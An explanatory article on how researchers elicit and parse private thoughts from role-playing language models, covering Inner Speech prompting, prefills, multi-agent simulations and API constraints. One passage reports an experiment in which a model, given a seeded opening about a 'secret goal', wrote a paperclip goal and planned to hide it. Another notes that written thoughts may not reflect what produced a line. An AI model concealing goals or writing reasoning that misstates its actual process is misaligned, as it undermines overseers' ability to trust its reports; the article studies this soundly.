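# Eliciting hidden mental states from role-playing language models

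## What a hidden mental state means when a model plays a character

A language model is a program that continues text. A role-playing model is one that someone has instructed or trained to continue a conversation as a character, with that character's job, history and temper. Researchers can also ask it to write the character's private thoughts alongside what the character says. They use these thoughts to build tests of social understanding, make characters more convincing and study simulated people. In each case, they assume the written thoughts record something, but it is not obvious what they record when a model writes them.

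*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) generated a conversation between two old friends, Liam and Ethan, by having two copies of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, talk to each other in character. Liam asks whether everything is okay, and Ethan says he has just been busy. When pressed, he admits that his restaurant is slow and that he is behind on his bills. Liam offers to look over his finances. "Man, I appreciate that, Liam, but I don't want to be a burden," Ethan replies, before giving in. The model also wrote a private thought for Ethan at that moment, in which he thinks that Liam is annoyed as well as concerned, and exasperated that Ethan did not come to him sooner.

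The reply doesn't reveal this. At other turns of the same conversation, the model wrote other thoughts for Ethan, including that Liam was happy to help and that Liam was a bit worried about getting involved. Either could have come before the same polite sentence. Ethan's earlier evasions may lead a reader to favor one of these thoughts, but the spoken line (the part of the output that the other character can read) is consistent with all of them. The character thought (the text that the model writes as the character's private thinking) therefore adds something that a reader could not have recovered from the line.

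### How a role-playing model produces a turn

The model's input is a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, followed by the dialogue so far. Shinoda and colleagues' system prompt gives the character's name, age, occupation, goal for the conversation, and personality, which is defined by five either/or traits such as agreeable or disagreeable. It also describes the scenario and gives the other character's name, age and job. It then instructs the model to write one sentence of thought in round brackets followed by one or two sentences of speech in quotation marks, a technique called Inner Speech prompting.

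From there the model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens w₁ to wₙ already present. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both the bracketed thought and the spoken line, and the model has no separate private channel. A thought is private only because brackets mark it off and software deletes it before the other character's turn. Since the thought comes first, it is part of the input when the model starts on the spoken line, so it can influence what the character says, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

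*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) shows that a chatbot playing 20 questions does not commit to an object when told to think of one, whereas a human player picks an object and sticks to it. The chatbot gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. Regenerating that last response can reveal this, because the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

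Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that the system could easily close this gap by recording a specific object in a hidden monologue. A character thought is this kind of monologue. Before the model writes the thought, the conversation makes Ethan more likely to hold some opinions of Liam than others. Writing the thought puts one opinion into words, and later text can build on it for as long as it stays in the model's input.

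### The role-play view

The 20-questions argument is part of a larger proposal about how to talk about chatbots. Shanahan and colleagues argue that everyday words such as "knows" and "wants" are hard to avoid but, taken literally, exaggerate how much these systems resemble people. So they propose describing a chatbot's talk as role play. The prompt describes a character, the most likely continuation is what someone fitting that description would say, and the everyday words apply to the character. Their example is a model whose training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It generates the statement that France are the champions. On their account, the model does not literally believe this but is playing a helpful, truthful character who believes what a well-informed person would have believed in 2018.

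"Role-Play with Large Language Models" distinguishes the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure that draws tokens from it, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear when it runs. The paper compares the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied one role, because the model starts with a spread of possible characters and narrows it as the dialogue goes on. It also rejects the idea that a chatbot has a true voice underneath its characters, and describes the chatbot as "role-play all the way down".

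Shanahan and colleagues limited their proposal to base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They wrote that the effect of later fine-tuning was unclear and might blur the line between simulator and character. Many role-playing models, including the Llama model behind Ethan, have been fine-tuned. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to trained assistants. They argue that further training refines one character, the Assistant, and leaves the basic arrangement of simulator and character in place. They compare the model to an author. In a story completed by a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing that continuation requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. They therefore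 argue that it is sensible to attribute beliefs to David, even if attributing them to the language model is fraught.

They are unsure how complete this picture is, and in particular whether a trained system might have goals that belong to no character. Shanahan and colleagues had denied that the simulator has any beliefs or goals. Studying a character's thoughts requires only the weaker claim that what is true of the character and what is true of the model are separate matters.

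### Three things the phrase can name

Someone who asks about Ethan's hidden mental state may be asking about the character, about a piece of text, or about a computation.

Ethan is short of money and, in the other story, David wants the job. These are facts about fictional characters. The profile, scenario and dialogue make them true, so a researcher can check them by reading that text or by asking several readers what they infer. Sometimes the check requires comparing several conversations. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model instructed to play a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows the age but not the mileage. A dealer who means to cheat will lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so a person who plays both buyers in turn can expose an intention that would not show in a single conversation.

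Other questions about a character have no answer yet. If nothing so far bears on whether Ethan resents Liam, rerunning the same turn should give varied answers. Shanahan and colleagues suggest a similar test for false statements, in which wide variation across regenerated answers suggests that the statement was made up, while little variation suggests that the character holds it steadily. The same test would show how much a scene has determined what its characters feel.

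The character thought is written out, so nobody has to infer that it exists. We can check its plausibility, meaning how well a reader judges it to fit the character and the scene, and whether it affected the spoken line. Readers of a novel usually accept what the narrator says a character is thinking. Shinoda and colleagues adopt a similar convention when they treat the written thought as the correct answer to a question about what the character felt. This stipulation can fail because a model can write a thought that clashes with the character's profile or the very next sentence. Marks and colleagues report a simple example outside fiction. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its reasoning trace (the working text that some models produce before an answer) that this was correct, but it began its answer with "No" and reversed itself a few words later.

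Marks and colleagues leave open whether a reasoning trace is part of the character, a depiction of what the Assistant is thinking, or a calculation that helps to produce the character. A bracketed thought under Ethan's name looks less ambiguous, but the model put his name there because it was prompted to.

"Hidden mental state" can also refer to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes text. Researchers can check for such a state by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the activations, or by altering the activations to see whether the output changes. The activations may not contain a lasting state such as "Ethan is embarrassed". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion that influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes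 but do not by themselves track any one character's feelings over time.

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Opus 4's text was a poor guide to the computation behind it. They began the model's private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with making paperclips, then planned how to keep this secret. Paperclip production is a stock example in stories of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's training would have encouraged that goal. They think it more likely that the model drew on familiar portrayals of AI to supply a secret for the character. The passage is almost worthless as evidence about what the model is set up to pursue, even though it is quite a good answer to what a fictional AI would hide.

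Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make a related distinction about tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. A model that gives the same answers as people may not reach them by the same computation. They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which animals show that they recognise themselves by touching a red mark on their own forehead when they see it in a mirror. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects red, so that it passes the test without recognising itself. Similarly, when a character's thought matches what human readers would infer, the match supports a claim about the character but does not show whether the model used the same computation as people.

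### First-order states, second-order states and false beliefs

Suppose Alice is frustrated and Bob thinks she is relieved. Alice's frustration is a first-order mental state, which is what a character believes, intends, wants, feels or knows. Bob's view of her is a second-order mental state, which is what one character thinks another's first-order state is. Bob's view is a false belief, but it would still be second-order if it were true.

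Psychologists use "false belief" more broadly. In the classic Sally-Anne task, as Hu and colleagues describe it, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child who understands false belief says that Sally will look on the table. Sally is wrong about where the sandwich is rather than about someone's mental state, which Shinoda and colleagues call a first-order false belief. They reserve "false belief" for cases like Bob's, and include cases where Bob is wrong about what Alice intends, wants, feels or knows, as well as what she believes.

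When models play characters, the reality in this definition is the private thoughts they write for those characters, whereas in the Sally-Anne story it is the narrator's statement of where the sandwich is. "Alice is frustrated" means that the model playing Alice wrote frustration as her private thought, and Bob's false belief is a mismatch between that text and the text written for Bob. Such mismatches can arise because neither model receives the other character's thoughts. Ethan's suspicion that Liam is exasperated is a second-order state about an emotion. Whether it is also a false belief depends on Liam's own thought at that point, which Ethan cannot read.

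### What people's reports of their own thinking are worth

Psychologists were asking people to describe their thinking, and disagreeing about how far to trust the descriptions, long before anyone asked a model. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In one study they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked directly. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the rate of the expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known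 brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that such reports come from common ideas about what would plausibly cause what. Their best evidence is that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants. They conceded that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people can never be accurate.

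A model that writes Ethan's thought from a profile and a transcript is like an outsider who has read a description of the situation. It can give a convincing reason for the behaviour without any access to the cause, so a convincing reason is weak evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which the thought states what led the model to produce the line. Shinoda and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson on the doubtful accuracy of self-report as one reason to use models instead of human participants. Using models removes the mismatch between report and mind only because the written thought is defined as the character's mind.

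Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the problem lay in the questions. People can report what they are attending to at the time, and a think-aloud instruction asks them to do this by saying whatever passes through their minds while they work. If they are asked afterwards about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon treat even a good report as data, like a reaction time, rather than as a direct view of the process, and a theory has to explain how the person came to produce it. If a subject merely agrees that she used subgoals to solve a problem, her answer shows little, since she could give it without consulting her memory. Her report is much harder to explain away if she at once names specific subgoals that fit the rest of the evidence.

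A character thought resembles thinking aloud in that it comes before the line rather than after it, but the two are less alike in other ways. Ericsson and Simon describe thinking aloud as mostly voicing what the task has already brought to mind. In their account, it changes the thinking only when the instructions require something the person would not otherwise have attended to. A prompt that asks for Ethan's feelings at every turn is that kind of instruction. The model will supply a feeling each time, even when the scene gave Ethan no particular reason to have one.

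## Writing a prompt that draws out private thoughts

A model writes a feeling for Ethan at every turn because the prompt asks for one, so the thoughts a researcher collects depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Shinoda and colleagues published their prompt in full. Their method, Inner Speech prompting, asks for one short thought of a chosen kind just before each spoken line. Other researchers have let the model write more freely, questioned silent characters, or asked for several thoughts at once and picked one.

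### The system prompt and the ten prefills

Shinoda and colleagues took 160 scenarios from SOTOPIA, an earlier environment in which language models with their own goals talk to each other. Examples include haggling over a second-hand item and asking for a donation to charity. The researchers sampled five pairs of characters for each scenario, which gave 800 conversations. Llama-3-70B-Instruct played both characters.

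Each copy of the model receives only its own character's goal and personality. One sentence of the system prompt describes the personality using one word from each of five pairs, which correspond to the "big five" traits of personality psychology: open or closed, conscientious or unconscientious, extraversive or introversive, agreeable or disagreeable, and neurotic or stable. Of the 32 possible combinations, 15 occur in the dataset.

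Shinoda and colleagues tested whether the assigned traits showed in the text by comparing pairs of conversations that differed in only one trait. They asked judges which version of the character showed more of that trait. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the intended version in 67.5 to 82.5 percent of cases, depending on the trait. Human judges did about as well on most traits but chose correctly in only 9 of 15 pairs for conscientiousness. The role-playing model therefore expressed its assigned personality, but loosely. The human figures are rough because there were only 15 pairs per trait.

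The system prompt asks for a thought in brackets, followed by a quoted line. It also names the kind of state to think about: belief, intention, desire, emotion or knowledge. It tells the model to base the line on the thought and to vary both from turn to turn. The brackets make it possible to find and delete the thought with a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text.

A model may not always follow an instruction, so the method also uses prefills, which are opening words of the output that the experimenter writes and the model continues. There are ten prefills, two for each kind of mental state. In the bottom row, "he/she" stands for the other character.

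| Prefill | Belief | Intention | Desire | Emotion | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | (I think | (I will | (I want | (I feel | (I know |
| Second-order | (I think that he/she thinks | (I think that he/she will | (I think that he/she wants | (I think that he/she feels | (I think that he/she knows |

The open bracket makes the model start writing in the private part of the format, and the verb sets the kind of mental state it writes about. For each kind of thought, Shinoda and colleagues found a substantial number of words that were unusually common in that kind, so the prefills did steer the content. The knowledge prefill may be the least revealing, because "I know" prompts a plain fact about the scene, such as that Ethan runs a restaurant, which the character may not need to hide.

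### The sampling formula

A conversation consists of exchanges. In each one, character A speaks and character B replies. In slightly simplified notation, exchange number i works like this:

uᵢᴬ, mᵢᴬ ~ πᴬ(u, m | sᴬ, Cᵢ₋₁, p₁)

uᵢᴮ, mᵢᴮ ~ πᴮ(u, m | sᴮ, Cᵢ₋₁, uᵢᴬ, p₂)

Here u is a spoken line (an utterance), m is a thought (a mental state), and π is the model playing the character in the superscript. The "~" means that the software draws the line and the thought at random from the probabilities that this model assigns. Everything to the right of the vertical bar is input. The system prompt is s, and Cᵢ₋₁ is the conversation up to the end of the previous exchange, with spoken lines only. The first-order and second-order prefills for the chosen kind of state are p₁ and p₂.

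B's input includes uᵢᴬ, the line A has just spoken, but not A's thought. A always writes first-order states, and B always writes second-order states about A. Shinoda and colleagues stopped at seven exchanges because longer conversations tended to become repetitive. Each conversation therefore yields 14 lines and 14 thoughts, for a total of 11,200 thoughts in the whole set.

The formula treats the line and the thought as one draw. In practice the model writes from left to right and the thought comes first, so if x is all the input, the probability splits into two factors:

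π(u, m | x) = π(m | x) × π(u | m, x)

The model first picks a thought that fits the input, and then a line that fits both the input and the thought.

### One exchange worked through

In the third exchange between Liam and Ethan, the kind of state is emotion. Liam is A, and C₂ contains the four lines spoken so far, which end with Ethan admitting he is behind on his bills.

The software gives the model Liam's system prompt and these four lines, and starts the output with "(I feel". Suppose the model continues with "worried that he is hiding how bad things are" and closes the bracket. (This thought is invented, but the lines and Ethan's thought are from the dataset.) The model then writes Liam's line in quotation marks. In it, Liam tells Ethan that he needs a plan and offers to look over his finances. The software stores the thought, removes it from the output, and adds the spoken line to the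 conversation.

Ethan speaks next. His copy of the model receives Ethan's system prompt, the four earlier lines and Liam's new one. Its output starts with "(I think that he feels". The model completes the thought with Ethan's belief that Liam feels a mix of concern and annoyance, has seen this coming and is exasperated that Ethan did not come to him sooner. It then closes the bracket and writes a line in which Ethan says he doesn't want to be a burden. The conversation C₃ now has six lines.

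A researcher can compare the two stored thoughts. If Liam was only worried, Ethan was right about the concern and wrong about the annoyance. A and B have different prefills because this comparison requires one character's feeling and the other's guess about it, both from the same moment.

### What the prompt settles in advance

The prefill forces Ethan to have a view of Liam's feelings at this moment, even if he would otherwise have been thinking about the restaurant or had no view at all.

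Each conversation also covers only one kind of state. To learn what Liam wants as well as what he feels, the researcher has to generate another conversation, in which the two men will say different things. The data therefore cannot show whether his wants and feelings are consistent at a single point. Liam also never writes down what he thinks Ethan feels. A simple change would remove much of this limitation. The researcher could stop at a given turn, run all the prefills on the same history, and let only one of the outputs become the character's actual turn. This would take several times as much computation per turn.

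Asking for different thoughts on different turns discourages the model from writing a mental state that stays the same, even though a person in Liam's position might be worried from start to finish. At other turns, Ethan's thoughts describe Liam as determined to take charge, or as warm and happy to help. Some of these changes may reflect the conversation, but a model that follows the instruction would produce changes anyway. Shinoda and colleagues present the method as a way to capture how mental states change during a conversation, and this instruction makes the changes harder to interpret.

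The prompt also tells the model to base the line on the thought, so any good fit between the two is partly due to that instruction.

Most of these restrictions are helpful for building a test. Short thoughts of a known kind are easy to compare and turn into questions, and thoughts from the same conversation can serve as wrong answers to each other's questions. The restrictions are less suitable for finding out what a character would think about if nobody had chosen the topic.

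### Open monologues and monologues about tactics

An open monologue lets the model choose the topic. *The Drama Machine* (Magee, Arora and colleagues, 2024) instead uses two instances of a language model for one character, named after Freud's parts of the mind. The "Ego" talks to the other characters. After a set number of turns, the "Superego" comments on what the Ego has heard and said, which adds an inner conversation to the outer one. Magee and colleagues staged a job interview and a detective story, each with and without the Superego, and judged that the character was more adaptive and nuanced when the Superego was present. They call the work exploratory, and it is based on two short plays.

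An open-ended monologue can address whatever matters in the scene, including conflicts that a list of prefills would not cover. But entries from different turns may have nothing in common, so researchers must sort them by hand or with another model before counting or comparing them. It is also debatable whether a separate critic's comments count as the character's own thoughts.

Since at least 2023, researchers have had chatbots write a hidden monologue before replying. To make ChatGPT behave less like a search tool, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023) gave it a thinking role and a speaking role in *Think Before You Speak*. In the thinking role, it decided whether the moment called for a conversational skill, such as asking a question, changing the subject or showing empathy, and wrote its reason in square brackets. In the speaking role, it wrote the reply, which was all the user saw. In one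 sample dialogue in the prompt, a user asks for a good movie. In the monologue, the chatbot reasons that knowing the user's preferred genre will allow a better recommendation, so it asks for the genre in its reply.

Four graduate students rated the results from 1 to 3. When ChatGPT played both sides of the conversation, its average score for seeming human rose from 1.64 to 2.65. A version that kept the skills and sample dialogues but dropped the monologue scored 2.20, so the monologue accounts for a little under half of the gain. Agreement among the raters was only fair, so these averages are less precise than they look.

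The monologues that Zhou and colleagues collected are mostly about tactics. In one conversation about poetry, the monologue includes a plan to share a personal experience so that the user feels understood, and ChatGPT then tells the user that it once wrote a poem about the rain. This monologue is a good guide to the reply's purpose, but it contains no belief or feeling that the reply could sincerely express.

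### Updating every character, including the silent ones

All of these methods produce thoughts around the moments when a character speaks. At a public meeting, most people are silent most of the time, and a researcher may want to know why. In *Think-Before-Speak*, Yang and Lee (2026) simulated a town hall meeting about a solar panel mandate in which every character updates a private record at every step. One cast had six characters whose views on climate change ran from alarmed to dismissive, and another had three pairs, each with a supporter and an opponent who were otherwise alike. Most of the results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

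The record is a form with fixed fields. The character describes its reasoning in a few words and states its current opinion. It then rates, from 0 to 1, how far the others' statements conflict with that opinion, how much tension the conflict causes, how motivated it is to reduce the tension, and how risky it would be to speak up. It also rates, from −1 to 1, whether the room seems to oppose or support its view. Finally, it picks a strategy (defend, qualify, converge, challenge, bridge or withhold), estimates how many seconds it needs to respond, and says whether it wants to speak.

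Yang and Lee took the numerical fields from two theories. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel tension when they meet claims that conflict with their own, and try to reduce it. The spiral of silence is the idea that people keep quiet when they believe their opinion is unpopular.

At each step, a controlling program prompts every character to update its record, collects the requests to speak, lets the character with the shortest estimated response time speak, and sends the chosen line to everyone. In a comparison condition, the characters speak in a fixed order. Since the model makes up the response times, the order of speakers in the open condition depends on its guesses about how quickly each imaginary person would react.

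Yang and Lee averaged the three numbers on conflict, tension and motivation into a dissonance index. Their index of silence pressure combined the risk of speaking with the opinion climate, reversed so that higher means more hostile. Under a fixed speaking order, a rise of 0.10 in dissonance multiplied the odds that a character wanted to speak by about 4.3, and the same rise in silence pressure multiplied them by about 0.24. When characters had to claim turns themselves, both relations were weaker, at roughly 2.1 and 0.48. Once a character wanted to speak, the two indices did little to predict whether it got the chance, which depended mainly on the rule for allocating turns.

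### Whether agreement among the fields shows more than coherence

These are the relations that the two theories predict, and the fields within each index also agree closely with each other. Yang and Lee report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 for dissonance and 0.92 for silence pressure. Alpha is a standard measure of whether the items of a questionnaire move together. In its standardized form it depends on only two quantities, the number of items k and their average correlation r:

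α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the dissonance index, k is 3 and r is 0.72, which gives an alpha of 0.89. The formula uses only data from the questionnaire. With human subjects, researchers usually treat a high alpha as a first step and then check the answers against behavior or other measures.

Even this first step shows less when a model fills in a form. The model writes all the numbers in one update and can see the field names, which include "dissonance_tension" and "motivation_to_reduce_dissonance". A model that has read about dissonance, or that only understands the words, will tend to rate both high or both low. The same goes for the link between silence pressure and wanting to speak. Like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, a model can draw on common ideas about cause and effect, and its answers would then reproduce the theory the fields came from.

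Yang and Lee set the speaking rule themselves, so a difference in results between the two rules cannot come from the model matching one of its own numbers to another. Letting characters claim the floor raised the dissonance index by 0.13 and silence pressure by about 0.15. This shows that the records change with the situation, but not that people would respond in the same way.

Yang and Lee say that the records are not validated measurements of human psychology, and suggest comparing them with human behavior, outside annotations or expert judgments. An easier check would be to use a separate model call to fill in each field without seeing the others, or to give the fields neutral names. If the correlations shrank sharply, they came mostly from filling in the form consistently. A researcher could also change one number by hand and see whether the character's next decision changes. The best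 argument for the design is that it leaves a record of characters who stay silent, which a transcript cannot do.

### Several candidate thoughts and a choice

Silence matters even more in Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to vote out a werewolf posing as one of them. In *Beyond What to Say*, Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) built players for a competition in which each player can send up to four messages a day, at any time. They adapted Inner Thoughts, an earlier framework for cooperative group chat, in which an agent keeps producing private thoughts and speaks when one seems worth saying.

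After a new message or ten seconds of silence, the agent looks up the three stored notes or earlier thoughts that best match the latest message. The model then writes four candidate thoughts. One is a quick reaction to the last few messages, in fewer than 15 words. The other three are more deliberate and also draw on a summary of the game and the retrieved notes.

In another call, the model scores each candidate from 1.0 to 5.0 for how strongly the character would want to say it now. The scoring prompt lists six considerations:

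- relevance to the current discussion
- natural fit with the conversation
- timing
- useful information
- strategic value
- the risk of raising suspicion or giving away a secret

Another call decides whose turn it is. If another player has addressed the agent, it always speaks, using its best thought. If nobody is due to speak, the agent speaks when its best deliberate thought scores at least 4.0. If someone else is due, the threshold is 4.3. When no deliberate thought scores high enough, the agent still has some chance of using its quick thought, so that it isn't silent for too long.

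In one game, the model plays George, the werewolf, and a player named Mei has already identified him. During a lull, the model's quick thought is that the discussion has stalled. Its highest-scoring candidate thought, at 4.4, is to make another player, Mio, explain again why she believes Mei, and George then asks her to. Most thoughts in this excerpt are plans for the next message, but one earlier thought that the agent retrieves from storage is about feeling tense.

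Much of this comes from the prompts. The prompt for deliberate thoughts instructs the model to give concrete guidance on what to say or do. The prompt for quick thoughts forbids any inference about another player's hidden role, honesty or motives, which leaves almost no room for second-order states. Some of the deception is also built in. The Possessed, a human character who sides with the werewolf, has a stored strategy note about falsely claiming to be the Seer, the player who can learn others' teams. Tanaka and colleagues gave this note a weight of one million, so the agent nearly always retrieves it. A private plan to lie in this role is therefore weak evidence that the model devised the deception itself.

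To test the design, Tanaka and colleagues had ten people watch replays of 60 games. Half of the games used the full system, and half used a simpler agent with no thoughts. The simpler agent answered when addressed, stayed quiet when another player was due to speak, and otherwise spoke 30 percent of the time. On a seven-point scale, the full system averaged higher on all six measures, including 5.0 against 4.3 for engagement and 3.9 against 3.3 for the timing of messages and silences. None of the differences was statistically significant. When asked which kind of game felt more natural and human, four viewers chose the simpler agent, three chose the full system and three called it a tie.

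Several viewers found the arguments in the full system's games better reasoned, but the most common complaint was that players ignored direct questions. Tanaka and colleagues blame the delay, since each decision needs five model calls instead of two. They also note that the thoughts changed both what the agents said and when, so even a clear win would not have shown that better timing was the cause.

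There is little evidence so far that the method improves conversation. But unlike the other designs, it gives researchers studying a character a list of things the character considered and kept to itself. The prompt asks for thoughts from different perspectives, so a varied list does not mean that the character is undecided.

### Before the line, after the line or from outside the scene

A private thought written before the character's spoken line can influence that line. This is useful when the character is meant to act on its private state, but it interferes with observing how the conversation would have gone if the model had not been asked for the thought.

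Asking afterwards avoids the drawback. The model writes the line first and the thought second, so the two factors change places:

π(u, m | x) = π(u | x) × π(m | u, x)

Asking for a character's private thought before or after the spoken line can change the mix of lines and thoughts that a language model produces. The two orders would give the same mix if both sampled from a single fixed probability distribution, but the model computes each continuation from the preceding text, and the prompts for the two orders differ. If the request for a thought arrives only after the line is complete, the line is what the character would have said anyway. The researcher can also ask as many questions as needed at that point and discard the answers before the conversation continues.

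If the model is asked for a thought after it has written the character's line, it can write a thought to match the line. Ericsson and Simon described a similar problem when people are questioned afterwards. If Ethan has just said that he doesn't want to be a burden, a thought about feeling like a burden is the obvious continuation, whatever led to the line. Asking for the thought first at least avoids this problem, because there is no written line to match yet.

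A researcher can also ask the model, as a reader rather than in character, what Ethan feels. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) tried this with a prefill. Before the model answers a question about a character, they start its output with "Let's put ourselves in Ethan's shoes", using that character's name. The model is given the transcript but not the character's goal or personality.

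The questions were made from the role-playing conversations, and the correct answer among four options was the thought written during the role-play. Llama 3 70B, which had written the thoughts, picked the right answer for 83.1 percent of first-order questions with this prefill and 81.4 percent without it. When answering from outside the scene, it therefore disagreed with its own written thought on about one question in six. This is probably due in part to the missing goal and personality, and in part to chance, since the model might have written a different thought on another run.

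Asking about a character from an outside observer's perspective is the right choice for learning what an observer could work out. It is a poor way to elicit a thought the character is supposed to be hiding, because the model can then use only what the conversation has already revealed.

### Prefills on current models

Inner Speech prompting depends on prefills, which some of the leading commercial models no longer accept. In 2025 Anthropic still recommended prefills for keeping a character consistent in role play, although they did not work with extended thinking, in which the model first writes a reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, both models return an error when a request includes a prefill, as Claude Fable 5 already did. The current version, Claude Fable 5.2, has mostly the same interface as 5.1, and Anthropic does not list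 a return of prefills among the changes. OpenAI's models did not support prefills in 2025, according to Shinoda and colleagues, who had to leave them out of their prefill tests. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can still use prefills, because they control the whole text that the model continues.

Anthropic suggests replacing the prefill with an instruction in the system prompt. How much worse this works seems to depend on the model. In the "Sally's Shoes" experiments, Shinoda and colleagues tested the same sentence as a prefill and as an instruction at the end of the input. On first-order questions, the small Llama 3 8B was 67.5 percent accurate with the prefill and 51.6 percent with the instruction, which was worse than using neither. The 70B version scored 83.1 percent with the prefill and 82.7 percent with the instruction. A strong current model will probably follow an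 instruction to begin with "I feel", though these results come from answering questions, not from writing thoughts in character.

To control the layout, developers can use Anthropic's structured outputs, which guarantee that a response fits a given template. The template can have separate fields for the thought and the spoken line, so the software doesn't have to search the text for brackets. The template does not by itself make the thought open with the right words, so the software should check for them and ask again if they are missing. Another workaround was to force the model to call a tool whose inputs include the thought. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects forced calls as well, so the developer has to ask for the call in the instructions, and the model may not make it.

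Always-on thinking in Claude Fable 5.1 matters more than the loss of the prefill. The model decides when and how much to think, so it may write a reasoning trace before it writes "I feel", and that trace can plan the character's thought and spoken line together. The model may then have chosen the line before writing the thought, even though the thought appears first in the reply.

Two smaller restrictions affect experiments. LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to many models, lists non-default values of temperature and top_p among the settings that Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept. Both settings control how much the output varies, so a researcher can rerun a turn to see whether Ethan's thought stays the same, but only at the default level of randomness. Claude Fable 5.2 also checks for edits to earlier turns and can return an error, which can cause problems for software that deletes each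 thought from the conversation before the next turn.

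## Keeping thoughts apart from speech and carrying them to the next turn

A role-play between two characters, Ethan and Liam, needs two copies of the conversation. Ethan's copy can contain his private thoughts but Liam's must not, so the software has to find where each thought ends before it passes Ethan's turn to Liam. It also has to either keep the thought in Ethan's copy for his next turn or drop it. Mistakes in either step are easy to miss, because the conversation usually still reads well when a character has seen the other's thoughts or lost his own.

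### Ways to mark off a thought

Brackets, such as the round ones in Shinoda and colleagues' format, are the simplest markers and work with any model that follows instructions. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of scenes from 771 well-known books, together with models trained on those scenes to play the characters. It instead puts thoughts in square brackets and physical actions in round ones, and leaves speech unmarked. In one example, a character thinks "I'm nervous, but we have to do this", takes a deep breath and starts to speak. Shinoda and colleagues' deletion step, if reused on this turn, would remove the breath and send the thought to everyone else in the scene.

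Tags are named markers at the start and end of a passage. They are rare in ordinary writing, so software is less likely to confuse them with something a character says. *CogDual* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has models reason about the scene between two "think" tags before replying. The reply has its own thoughts and actions, marked as in CoSER, so the software has to remove two layers of private text.

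Putting a character's thoughts in a "think" tag is risky because some reasoning models use the same tag name for their own reasoning traces. Chat software often deletes these traces from earlier turns, and it can delete the character's thoughts with them.

Structured fields go further than tags alone. Inside the tags, Liu and colleagues' models write JSON, a text format in which every piece of information has a named field. Some fields cover what the other characters are doing, feeling and intending, and others cover the character's own memories, emotions and plans. A program can fetch each field by name, and broken syntax or a missing field produces an error. Liu and colleagues threw out training examples with missing fields. But the model can still put a gesture or a line of dialogue in a field named "thought", because the name guarantees only that the field contains text.

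The software can also generate the two parts separately. LMQL's *Internal Reasoning* uses LMQL, a programming language for controlling language models, to build a marketing chatbot with an anxious and slightly paranoid personality. The program writes the label "Internal Reasoning:" and lets the model continue until it reaches a line break or begins the next label. It stores the result in one variable, then writes "External Answer:" and stores what follows in another. Only the answer goes to the user. This method doesn't rely on the model to close a bracket at the end of the thought, but it cuts off any thought that continues into a second paragraph.

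Two separate model calls can also keep thoughts apart from speech, without a special language. The first call generates only the thought, and the second takes that thought as input and generates the spoken line. The model may have to process the whole conversation twice per turn, which takes more computation, but the software never has to search the text for the boundary between thought and speech.

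### A small parser and three bad outputs

One line of Python is enough to parse the format with round brackets and quotation marks:

```
match = re.fullmatch(r'\(([^()]*)\) "([^"()]*)"', output)
```

The pattern accepts an output only if it consists of a thought in brackets, a space and a spoken line in quotation marks, with no other brackets or quotation marks where they would cause confusion.

Shinoda and colleagues' released code contains nearly the same pattern, but applies it only after a conversation ends. During the conversation, the code uses a looser rule that deletes everything from the first opening bracket on a line to the last closing one. The table shows the result of applying each rule to four invented versions of a turn by Liam.

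| Liam's output | What the looser rule passes to Ethan | What the strict pattern does |
|---|---|---|
| (I feel worried about him) "Let me look at your finances." | The spoken line | Accepts the turn |
| (I feel worried about him "Let me look at your finances." | The whole output, including the thought | Rejects the turn |
| (leans forward) "Let me look at your finances." | The spoken line, without the gesture | Accepts the turn and stores the gesture as a thought |
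| (I feel worried about him) "I'm worried about you. Let me look at your finances." | The worry and the offer | Accepts the turn |

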